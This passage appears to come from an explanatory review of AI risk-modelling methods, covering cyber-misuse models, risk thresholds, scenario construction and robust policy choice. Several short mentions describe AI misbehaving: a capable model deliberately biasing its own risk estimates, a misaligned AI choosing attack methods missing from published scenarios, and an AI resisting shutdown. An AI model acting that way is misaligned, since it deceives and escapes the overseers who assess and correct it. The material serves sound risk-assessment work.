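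The bands are wide because no data would support precise figures. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor puts the first between 10% and 100% and the other two between 1% and 10%, the product is between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold range. If the three true values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their bands on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% chance of being between about 0.005% and 0.2%, which is still about a 45-fold range. But an assessor who is too optimistic about one probability may be too optimistic about all three, in which case the full thousandfold range is the safer guide.

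### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, study fewer scenarios in more depth. They calculate risk by multiplying how often a chain of events begins, the chance that it runs to the end, and the harm it causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this six-step method to cyberattacks.

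1. The modellers choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, from which they developed nine scenarios, favouring plausible attacks with precedents.
2. They divide each attack into the steps it requires, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the success rate of each step and the damage, all for attackers who don't use AI.
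4. They choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of security contests, and BountyBench, which is closer to attacks on working software.
5. Experts estimate how AI would change each number. One question might be how likely a criminal gang is to write a certain kind of malicious software if a particular benchmark task is the hardest that its AI system can reliably solve. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links benchmark scores to success rates.
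6. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

In the last step, each draw uses one expert's answers throughout. This avoids randomly mixing different people's views, which nearly halved the average in Bates's calculation.

To test the expert review in the third step, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and noticing a wrong probability is easier than estimating one correctly.

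To save the experts' time, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Even if AI made such a step certain to succeed, the risk would rise by at most 18% (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18). The omission matters more in a long chain, because making three such steps certain could raise the risk by up to 63%.

### When several steps improve together

In an abstract version of such a chain, attackers make ten attempts a year and must complete three steps, with success rates of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each attempt has a 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8% chance of success, so they can expect 0.08 successes a year, or one every 12 to 13 years. If AI doubles all three success rates, the expected number rises to 0.64 a year, or one about every 19 months. The risk is then eight times higher, though a test of any single step would show only a doubling.

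Suppose that each doubling has only a 50% chance of happening. If the three are independent, each multiplies the risk by 1.5 on average, and together they multiply it by 1.5³, or about 3.4. If a single advance in AI would cause all three, the multiplier is equally likely to be 8 or 1, and the average is 4.5. The second case may be closer to the truth because, as Jackson and colleagues note, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

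The SaferAI method captures part of this dependence by linking the steps to benchmark scores. But it doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people. If the number of attempts in the example also has an even chance of doubling, the expected multiplier is 6.75 when the doubling is independent of the joint rise in success rates and 8.5 when the two always occur together. Leaving out the link therefore makes the estimate about a fifth too low.

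### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI of October 2025 than when they used none. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In the models, AI didn't consistently help amateurs more than experts, or the reverse. All four factors (attackers, attempts, success rates and damage) contributed to the increases. Murray and colleagues call the results tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

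Their reasons for caution are clearest in the one scenario that human experts assessed in full, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges at all. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked that baseline.

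Filling in all nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer in the role of five different security experts. In the ransom scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors in quantities multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per attack are all 30% too low, the total is about a third of what it should be. Claude also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would have less effect than a weaker one.

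The averages hide rare disasters. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion, the average cost is about $11 million. A range around that average would show how uncertain the $11 million estimate is, but not that each attack has a 1% chance of costing $1 billion. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### Networks for setting thresholds

AI developers often describe the risks they will not accept in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to people making biological weapons. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such phrases with a threshold probability. Crossing it would trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. The paper suggests calculating the probability with a Bayesian network. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to combine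 the steps of particular attacks, while the network in this paper represents broader conditions, including how good the defences are.

One of its applications is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords. As an invented example, a regulator might tolerate a 2% yearly chance that phishing causes a loss of more than $1 billion. The chance depends on two things:

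| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI is poor at phishing | 1% | 0.5% |
| AI is good at phishing | 4% | 1% |

Before anyone tests the AI system, there is a 30% chance that it is good at phishing and a 50% chance that defences are weak. The chance of the loss is about 1.3%, which is acceptable. A test then shows that the system is good at phishing. The chance of the loss rises to 2.5%, which triggers a pause. If companies improve their security until the chance of weak defences is only 20%, the chance of the loss falls to 1.6% and the pause can end.

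The 4% in the table is a judgement, though. If experts think it could be from 2% to 8%, the final figure could be from 1.2% to 2.4%, and the regulator needs a rule for which end to use. The workshop report suggests that enforcing a threshold may require cautious, high estimates, whereas deciding which safeguard to work on first may require only a rough estimate.

California's Senate Bill 53 already sets a threshold of harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The workshop report describes this as a step towards measurable limits, but a limit on damage must also specify a probability before anyone can compare it with a risk model's output.

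Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five use deterministic requirements as well as probabilities. A system must meet these requirements however unlikely the danger is. For example, a rule might require a reactor to withstand the loss of its largest pump. Developers can't yet give comparable guarantees for AI because they don't understand its internal workings well enough, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe systems.

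### Checking a model before the catastrophe

Analysts have no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop didn't resolve this problem.

In the abstract chain, a year without a successful attack is only weak evidence for the original success rates over the doubled ones. The chance of such a year is 92% at the original rates and 52% at the doubled rates. Five such years in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chances are 67% and 4%, but by then developers would have replaced their AI systems several times.

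Failed attacks provide evidence sooner than successful ones. If there are ten attempts a year and each has a 40% chance of getting past the first step, seven or more will get past it in only about 5% of years. If AI has doubled that chance to 80%, seven or more will get past it in 88% of years. Defenders who can count attempts may therefore detect a change at the first step within a year. They will learn much less about the last step, because at the original rates fewer than one attempt a year gets that far.

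Researchers can study a late step directly with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without help from AI. Workshop participants suggested using such trials to check parts of a causal model, even if nobody can check the whole. A trial might start novices at the third step and measure how many complete it. The result would still be uncertain, since a laboratory target may be easier to attack than a real one.

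Incident records have other weaknesses. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped an attacker, and companies may not report their failures. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, attacks made without it will also become harder to find, so the baseline that SaferAI's method needs may disappear.

### Whose estimates, and of which scenarios

When data are missing, the estimates come from judgement, and the workshop's participants disagreed about whose judgement to use. Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. Superforecasters are better trained in probability, but they may not know enough to judge one technical step in an attack. Language models are cheap and always available, but using them is partly circular, because they would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. They might reproduce errors in their training data, and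 a more capable system might deliberately bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if it is no more accurate.

The choice of scenarios may matter more than the estimates. Nine scenarios can't cover all cybercrime, and Murray and colleagues admit that their method favours familiar attacks, though they think this is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months. For simplicity, they also left out the usual allowance for causes that nobody has modelled. Participants in the workshop concluded that many such models estimate only a lower limit. The true total would be twice the estimate if the nine scenarios cover half of all the damage and ten times the estimate if they cover a tenth, and no test can yet show which is closer.

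### The charge of false precision

A figure such as $3.2 million a year can look like a measurement even if it comes from a dozen guesses. Some workshop participants thought that adding detail makes this worse when there is little evidence. Murray and colleagues think that the narrow questions in a detailed model are easier to answer, but that each expert may imagine a different kind of attack, and the combined answers may then describe an attack that could never happen.

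They reply that new data can prove a number wrong more easily than a vague word. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from ransom attacks by ten, and the damage hardly changes, the model needs revision. This argument works well for common crimes, which produce new data every year, although a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, as the quiet years in the abstract chain show. An explicit assumption about a catastrophe still lets critics say exactly where they disagree, but the disagreement may last a long time.

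How much false precision matters depends on what people use the number for. In the abstract chain, halving the success rate of any one step halves the total, whatever the rates are. A defender choosing whether to halve the rate at the first step or the third can compare the costs and ignore the total. If there are alternative routes, as in the stolen records example, the defender does need the numbers. A regulator whose limit is 0.1 successes a year needs an accurate total even for the simple chain. The chain's estimated total of 0.08 is below the limit, but if all three success rates are really a tenth higher than estimated, the true figure is 0.106 and the regulator has approved something that exceeds the limit.

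Workshop participants favoured keeping several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most, and that may be enough to make a decision. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have been accurate in the past. Nobody can do this yet for AI catastrophes. Models that depend on the same experts and benchmarks may also give similar results because they share the same errors.

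### Who builds and maintains the models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling and risk estimation. It calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on a definition.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, quotes the Code's description of risk modelling as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". A flowchart without numbers seems to meet this description. Chin draws several, including one that leads from a model with dangerous biological knowledge to the release of a weapon and then to mass casualties. Such a chart can show where to intervene, but not which of two interventions would prevent more deaths. Two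 developers could therefore both follow the Code and produce results that nobody can compare.

Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the first version of each model and outsiders to challenge it. Developers know their systems best but have a commercial reason to report low risks. The report adds that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer to which it also sells services. Participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together results from many independent models, but noted that governments can pressure a body that works by consensus. They also suggested giving full access only to trusted technical bodies, because publishing every detail could help attackers.

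A risk model also needs regular maintenance, and participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up with AI. They generally preferred to update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, rather than only on a fixed timetable. To make this practical, they proposed keeping a record of the evidence behind each assumption. If a new system was good at phishing, for example, the record would show which estimates had assumed that AI wasn't.

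## Systematic construction of scenarios

The SaferAI researchers chose which cyberattacks to study from a list of combinations, and analysts can describe whole futures in a similar way. A scenario is a description of a possible future that analysts study without claiming it is the likely one. Someone who starts with a plausible story may never think of unfamiliar combinations. Systematic methods list the combinations first and then remove the ones that don't make sense.

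### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, analysts list the dimensions of a problem and the possible states of each one, then keep the combinations whose parts are consistent with one another. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s and used it to look for new jet engine designs. Tom Ritchey, a Swedish researcher, later adapted it for policy problems, using a computer to keep track of the combinations.

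A simple example for AI might have three dimensions: the speed of progress (fast or slow), the number of leading developers (one or several) and oversight (none, national or international). These give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Analysts then check each pair of states for consistency. Suppose they decide that countries could not agree on international oversight in time if progress were fast, and that no government would leave a single dominant developer without oversight. Each judgement removes two combinations, which leaves eight.

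| | No oversight | National | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, one developer | Ruled out | Kept | Ruled out |
| Fast progress, several developers | Kept | Kept | Ruled out |
| Slow progress, one developer | Ruled out | Kept | Kept |
| Slow progress, several developers | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The table can also show people implications of their views that they hadn't noticed. For example, anyone who accepts both judgements and expects fast progress by a single developer must also expect national oversight.

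Comparing pairs saves no work in this example, which has 16 pairs and only 12 combinations, but it does in larger problems. Ten dimensions with three states each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and ruling out one pair removes 6,561 combinations.

Checking states in pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three states. For example, a staircase lamp with two switches may be on when the switches are in the same position and off otherwise. The lamp and switches have eight combinations of states. Every pair of states is possible, because either position of a switch can occur with the lamp on or off, and with either position of the other switch. But four of the eight combinations are impossible, such as both switches up with the lamp off.

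Some judgements are also stronger than others. A lamp that is both on and off is a logical contradiction, whereas "no international oversight if progress is fast" is a forecast about diplomacy, and it could be wrong because countries might sign a treaty before progress speeds up. If the analysts treat their forecast as a contradiction, they will never consider how such a treaty might work.

### Cross-impact balance

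Two states may be compatible but unlikely to last together. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, also accounts for how strongly each state promotes or hinders another. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) describes a version that scores each influence from −3 to +3.

To test a scenario, the analyst takes each dimension in turn and adds up the support that each of its possible states receives from the rest of the scenario. If zᵢ is the scenario's state in dimension i, and C(zᵢ, l) is the score for its influence on state l of dimension j, then the total for l is

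θⱼ(l) = Σ C(zᵢ, l), added up over every dimension i other than j.

The scenario is consistent if, in every dimension, its own state has the highest total or ties for it.

For example, the comparison of pairs did not rule out the combination of fast progress, several developers and no oversight. Suppose experts give these scores for the influences on oversight.

| Influence from | No oversight | National | International |
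|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Several developers | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | +3 | −3 |

National oversight has the highest total, but the scenario assumes no oversight, so it is inconsistent. Replacing "none" with "national" fixes this, but the analyst must then recheck the other two dimensions, because oversight affects them as well. If the presence of several developers contributes +2 to fast progress and national oversight contributes −1, fast progress has a total of +1. If the scores for slow progress are the opposite, its total is −1, so fast progress still has the higher total. The new scenario is consistent if the scores also favour several developers over one.

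The standard method adds scores, so it can't represent interactions, where the strength of one influence depends on other states. For example, it can't represent a lamp controlled by two switches, where turning the upstairs switch up promotes "on" only if the downstairs switch is also up. Analysts can add special rules for such cases. In a model of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross added a rule that fast permitting helps electricity grid construction more when public acceptance is high.

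### Simulated experts

That model had 15 dimensions with three states each, which required 1,890 scores. To avoid the cost of a human panel, Ross and Ross had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts who debated each score, agreed on it and rated their confidence in it. Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050, adding random shocks and varying the scores at random, by more where confidence was low. Next, the language model played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, who compared four of the paths and chose one.

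Ross and Ross say that this approach can produce new scenarios in days instead of months. They also kept more than 250,000 words of discussion, so a reader can trace the reason for each score. But they report no comparison with human experts, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Five characters simulated by one model are likely to share its errors. The chosen path reaches net-zero emissions, but the stakeholders had been instructed to prefer paths that do.

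The paper tries the method only on energy, though it suggests using it in other fields. The future of AI would be a harder subject because less is established about what influences what, and the simulated experts might just repeat popular opinions.

### A survey of AI futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a variant of morphological analysis to study advanced AI. Their 14 dimensions include the capability of AI, the speed of the transition to it, competition between countries or companies, and governance. Four dimensions have four states (which they call "conditions") and ten have three, which gives the 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations they report. They report 47 conditions in total, but their definitions and printed calculation both give 46. This error doesn't affect the number of combinations.

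They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums to rate each condition separately for its likelihood and its impact on society and security. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood but only 42 for impact, which many experts found harder to judge. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaps from human level to superintelligence within days | 0.45 | 0.88 |
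| Countries compete in an AI arms race | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AI systems that seek power are the main technical danger | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| One company or government programme controls advanced AI | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Leading companies in several countries have it | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The respondents thought a sudden leap, or control by a single organisation, was less likely than competition among several organisations but would be more serious if it happened. They rated power-seeking much higher than Kilian and colleagues had expected.

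The likelihood ratings can show which conditions the respondents found more plausible than others, but they are not probabilities. The three possible periods for the arrival of advanced AI (within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, and later) received ratings of 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51 even though at most one of the periods can be right.

### Why averages cannot reveal interaction

Kilian and colleagues built scenarios by pairing conditions from different dimensions and averaging each pair's ratings. The impact ratings for two levels of capability and two speeds of transition combine as follows.

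| | Slow transition (0.20) | Fast transition (0.88) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate capability (0.47) | 0.335 | 0.675 | 0.34 |
| Artificial general intelligence (0.74) | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The difference is the same in both rows because it is always half the gap between 0.88 and 0.20. The respondents may have believed that speed matters far more when AI is highly capable, but averaging separate ratings can't show this because it makes every interaction zero.

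Averaging likelihoods can also rate an impossible combination above a plausible one. The study defines low capability as AI that stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, and a fast transition as a leap from human-level AI to superintelligence. The two cannot occur together, yet their ratings of 0.27 and 0.45 average 0.36. Low capability with a slow transition is a plausible combination, but it averages only 0.30. Even if the ratings were probabilities, the first combination could not have a probability above 0.27, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is on its own.

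A consistency check should have removed the contradictory pair. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones, but the 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across different dimensions. Counting the appendix's three further scenarios about superintelligence as a fifteenth dimension brings the total to 1,119, so the check seems to have removed pairs within the same dimension and hardly any others.

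An algorithm then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a future for each. In "Balancing Act", progress is slow and advanced AI takes more than 40 years. In "Accelerating Change", companies are powerful and technology moves faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", advanced abilities emerge from many communicating systems. In "Emergence", a secretive programme makes a sudden leap during an arms race. This scenario received the lowest likelihood and the highest impact of the four. It contains many of the high-impact conditions because the algorithm grouped conditions by their scores. Similar scores do not show that conditions would occur together.

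Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between ratings. These may show which opinions go together, but not whether one condition would change the effect of another. To learn that, researchers have to ask about combinations of conditions. One person could hardly judge 981 pairs, but if 79 respondents judged 62 pairs each, every pair would receive about five judgements.

### Scenarios for policymakers

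The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios completed in April 2025. The team reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions. The questions included whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster, whether one developer would be at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, would agree to restrict the most powerful models.

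Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team compared answers in pairs and triples, and discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210. The team then discussed which differences mattered to policymakers, and grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines on that basis. This grouping reduced the number by a much larger factor than the exclusions did.

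The team also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The reason was unrelated to consistency. The team excluded this combination "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This makes sense for people preparing for harm, but a reader who counted the scenarios would overestimate how likely freely available models are to be misused on a large scale. The Centre for Future Generations chose not to give the scenarios probabilities, and the number of scenarios that share a feature doesn't show how likely that feature is.

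Another exclusion removed too much. Except in scenarios with an international agreement, the team ruled out any combination in which one developer had a clear lead of at least a year and the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the developer in front is American, but both can hold if it is Chinese, and the exclusion removed that possibility too.

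The published scenarios reflect expert judgement as much as the original combinations, because feedback from about 20 outside experts changed the storylines further. In the first draft, an arms race between the United States and China led to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, cautious rivalry was more plausible, so the team wrote both endings. After Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released strong models, the team also added an ending with many competing developers.

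According to the Centre for Future Generations, the UK Government Office for Science also used morphological analysis for its AI scenarios for 2030, and Norwegian planners have used it for security policy. The think tank cited the British example to support its choice of method, but this is weak support because two organisations can choose the same method without either having shown that it leads to better decisions.

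### What the chosen dimensions leave out

A systematic search can only find combinations of the states on its list, so its results can depend heavily on which dimensions are included. None of the nine questions behind the 2025 scenarios covers whether AI agents communicate with one another, so no combination of answers could have pointed to the Hugging Face incident. The 2022 study did include an "AI ecology" of interacting systems, and its scenario "Shadow Intelligent Networks" described groups of agents that organise themselves and become hard to control. That scenario resembles the incident only loosely, since in it advanced AI arrives between 2042 and 2062.

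Analysts can't include every factor, because each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations. The Centre for Future Generations left out public backlash, job losses and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because it saw them mainly as causes or effects of the nine factors it kept. Writers can still add such events when they write a scenario's story, and the scenario "Hot War" includes an invasion of Taiwan. But nobody has then systematically checked how these events combine with the other factors.

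Yes-or-no questions also leave out differences of degree. If AI makes research 2.9 times faster, the answer to the question about research is "no", the same as if AI gave no help at all. Allowing three answers to each question would capture more of these differences but would raise the number of combinations from 512 to 19,683.

### Events that nobody has imagined

Unawareness is harder to deal with because nobody can add an event they haven't thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for finding such events a few at a time. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those they have neither observed nor imagined. An event moves from the third class to the second when somebody thinks of it, and into the first when it happens.

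Their inspiration is an American programme for terrorism insurance, which sends insurers detailed descriptions of attacks that have never happened. One describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks each insurer to estimate its losses. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI in a repeating loop:

1. Scenario writers describe a catastrophe in detail, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
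2. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. An agency combines these estimates with evidence from real events and publishes the scenario and the new total.
4. The writers begin another scenario.

Keeping the writers and underwriters separate should help control exaggeration. A writer may become attached to a frightening plot, but an underwriter can still give it a very low probability.

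The formal model treats each type of catastrophe as a random event with an average rate of λ per year and an average loss of ξ per event, so the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst who relies on history estimates λ as N/T, the number of events divided by the years of observation. If the true rate is 0.02, or once in 50 years, and each event causes a loss of 500 units, the expected loss is 10 units a year. The chance of seeing no such event in 20 years is e^(−0.02 × 20), or about 67%, and the analyst would then estimate the rate as zero. There is a 27% chance of exactly one event, which gives an estimate of 0.05, 2.5 times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many possible histories, but the analyst observes only one history.

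If history shows no events and the underwriters put the rate at 0.03, their expected loss is 15 units a year, which is 5 too high, whereas the estimate from history alone is 10 too low. People outside the loop may still think of the event themselves. If the probability of this is π, the model implies that they underestimate the loss by (1 − π)λξ on average, or 7 units a year when π is 0.3.

This advantage depends on the underwriters being fairly accurate, and the model assumes that their errors in judging losses average zero. Adding an imagined event to the total improves the estimate for that event only if the figure added is less than twice the true value. If the underwriters put the rate at 0.05, for example, they are wrong by 15 units, which is worse than ignoring the event. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios,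 but this is true only within that limit. The limit is hard to meet for rare events. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight.

The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in bursts after somebody discovers a new weakness. They add that a misaligned AI system could read the published scenarios and choose a method that isn't in them. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce this danger, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

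Comparing lists of catastrophes from independent teams gives a rough idea of how many remain unimagined. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If two teams each list 20 catastrophes and have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together the teams have listed 30, so about 10 are missing. If they have 16 in common, the estimated total is 25 and only one is missing. But teams with the same training may overlap because they have the same blind spots, so a large overlap is reassuring only if the teams are really different. Carpenter and colleagues recommend diverse teams for a related reason, because writers tend to favour dramatic events and dangers they already understand.

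### The pull of a good story

Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but it can also make the story more convincing. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than to an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America. The second event includes the first, so it can't be less likely.

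A story also encourages readers to see causes where there are none. In the path that the simulated stakeholders chose for Germany, climate policy becomes stricter in 2045 and public acceptance falls by 2050. The computer drew these two changes independently and at random, but together they look like a backlash.

Leaving out probabilities, as the Centre for Future Generations did, avoids false precision, but readers can still form an impression of how likely a scenario is. The loop between writers and underwriters deals with this problem more directly, though the underwriters read the same vivid text. An agency could test whether the detail sways people by asking one group for the probability of a broad class of events, such as any AI-assisted attack on a city's transport, and another group for the probability of one detailed attack of that kind. If the second group gives the higher probability,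 the detail has probably misled them, and the agency could treat the first group's answer as an upper limit for the detailed attack.

The agency needs to group attacks into classes because the chance of an attack at one particular street corner on one particular morning is almost zero. A detailed scenario helps underwriters estimate the damage, but the rate should be estimated for the whole class. The classes must not overlap if the agency wants to add their rates. If two classes each have a rate of 0.02 a year and share half their events, their combined rate is 0.03, not 0.04.

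Detail can also show where to intervene, a use that depends less on how probable the scenario is. Carpenter and colleagues describe a scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI system to plan a poison attack on the New York subway. The attacker has to question the system about chemicals and then get into a laboratory, and the authorities could intervene at either point.

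## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

The policy that works best in one future may fail badly in another, so a government can't choose a policy from a set of scenarios alone. When nobody can predict which future will occur, the government can look for a robust policy, meaning one that performs acceptably in many possible futures.

### Three policies and three futures

Suppose a government is choosing between light rules for AI (policy A), moderate safeguards (B) and strict limits (C). AI is easy to control in Future 1, causes frequent accidents in Future 2 and is very hard to control in Future 3. The table gives invented numbers for each policy's benefit to the country in each future.

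| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | −200 |
| B | 70 | 60 | −40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 30 |

A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any policy achieves in that future. The best results here are 100, 60 and 30. Subtracting each policy's results from these gives its regrets.

| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Worst regret |
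|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 230 | 230 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

C has the smallest worst-case regret, so a government following this rule would adopt the strict limits. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but following it can mean choosing a policy with a much lower average payoff. If Future 3 has a 10% chance and the other two are equally likely, B yields 54.5 units on average and C yields 39.

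If p is the probability of Future 3 and the other two futures remain equally likely, the average results are:

A: 70 − 270p

B: 65 − 105p

C: 40 − 10p

A has the highest average if p is below about 3%, B if p is between about 3% and 26%, and C if p is above about 26%. Officials whose estimates of p run from 5% to 20% can therefore agree on B without settling on a value. The exact value affects the choice only if their range includes about 3% or 26%.

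The list of futures can matter even more than their probabilities. Without Future 3, the worst regrets are 20 for A, 30 for B and 60 for C, so the same rule picks A, the policy that does worst in Future 3. Including Future 3 changes that choice, even if its probability is one in a million.

### Robust decision making

Real choices usually involve far more than three futures. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, uses a computer to test plans in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) recommend starting with a plan and searching for the futures in which it fails, whereas analysts traditionally start with a prediction and look for the plan that suits it best.

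Decision-makers first list their goals, their options and what they don't know. A computer then runs a proposed plan through many combinations of assumptions, and analysts look for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Everyone involved uses these findings to revise the plan and to judge whether each revision is worth its cost. They repeat the cycle until the plan holds up well enough.

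RAND did this in 2007 for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing region of southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. The agency counted the plan as a failure in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its original estimate.

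The model covered 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and other conditions, and the plan failed in nearly 120 of them. The cases covered a range of assumptions without showing how likely each one was, so this result doesn't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The analysis also showed that the plan failed because of high costs, which occurred only when three conditions were present together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. These conditions interact, so an analyst who varied them one at a time would have missed the danger.

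RAND then compared ways to revise the plan. In one version, the agency kept the same early investments but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and acted if it grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and storage of water from wet years. That version failed in 25 cases, so most of the improvement came from monitoring and adjusting. Further measures would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

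Another case shows how much one assumption can matter. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other share. Congress renewed the guarantee, but RAND's analysis may not have changed any votes.

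Both accounts come from the method's developers. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that nobody can yet observe the long-run results of policies chosen this way. The existing studies look at how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them.

### Adaptive plans

The revised water plan is adaptive, meaning that it sets out what to do now, which signs to watch for (planners call these "signposts"), and how to change course if one appears.

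In the three-policy example, the government could begin with B and switch to C if a signpost, such as an AI system resisting shutdown, showed that Future 3 was arriving. If switching late lowers the result by 10 units, this plan yields 70, 60 and 20 in the three futures. Its worst regret is 30, half that of C, and it has the highest average result for any p between about 2% and 71%.

These figures assume that the signpost always appears in time and never appears by mistake. Suppose instead that the government misses it half of the time in Future 3 and wrongly sees it a fifth of the time in the other futures. The average results fall to 62, 54 and −10, and the adaptive plan is the best choice only if p is between about 19% and 31%. For somewhat lower values of p, it is better to adopt B and ignore the signpost, because the false alarms do more harm than the warnings prevent. If the damage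 in Future 3 always came before the signpost, watching for the signpost would achieve nothing.

### A pilot for AI emergencies

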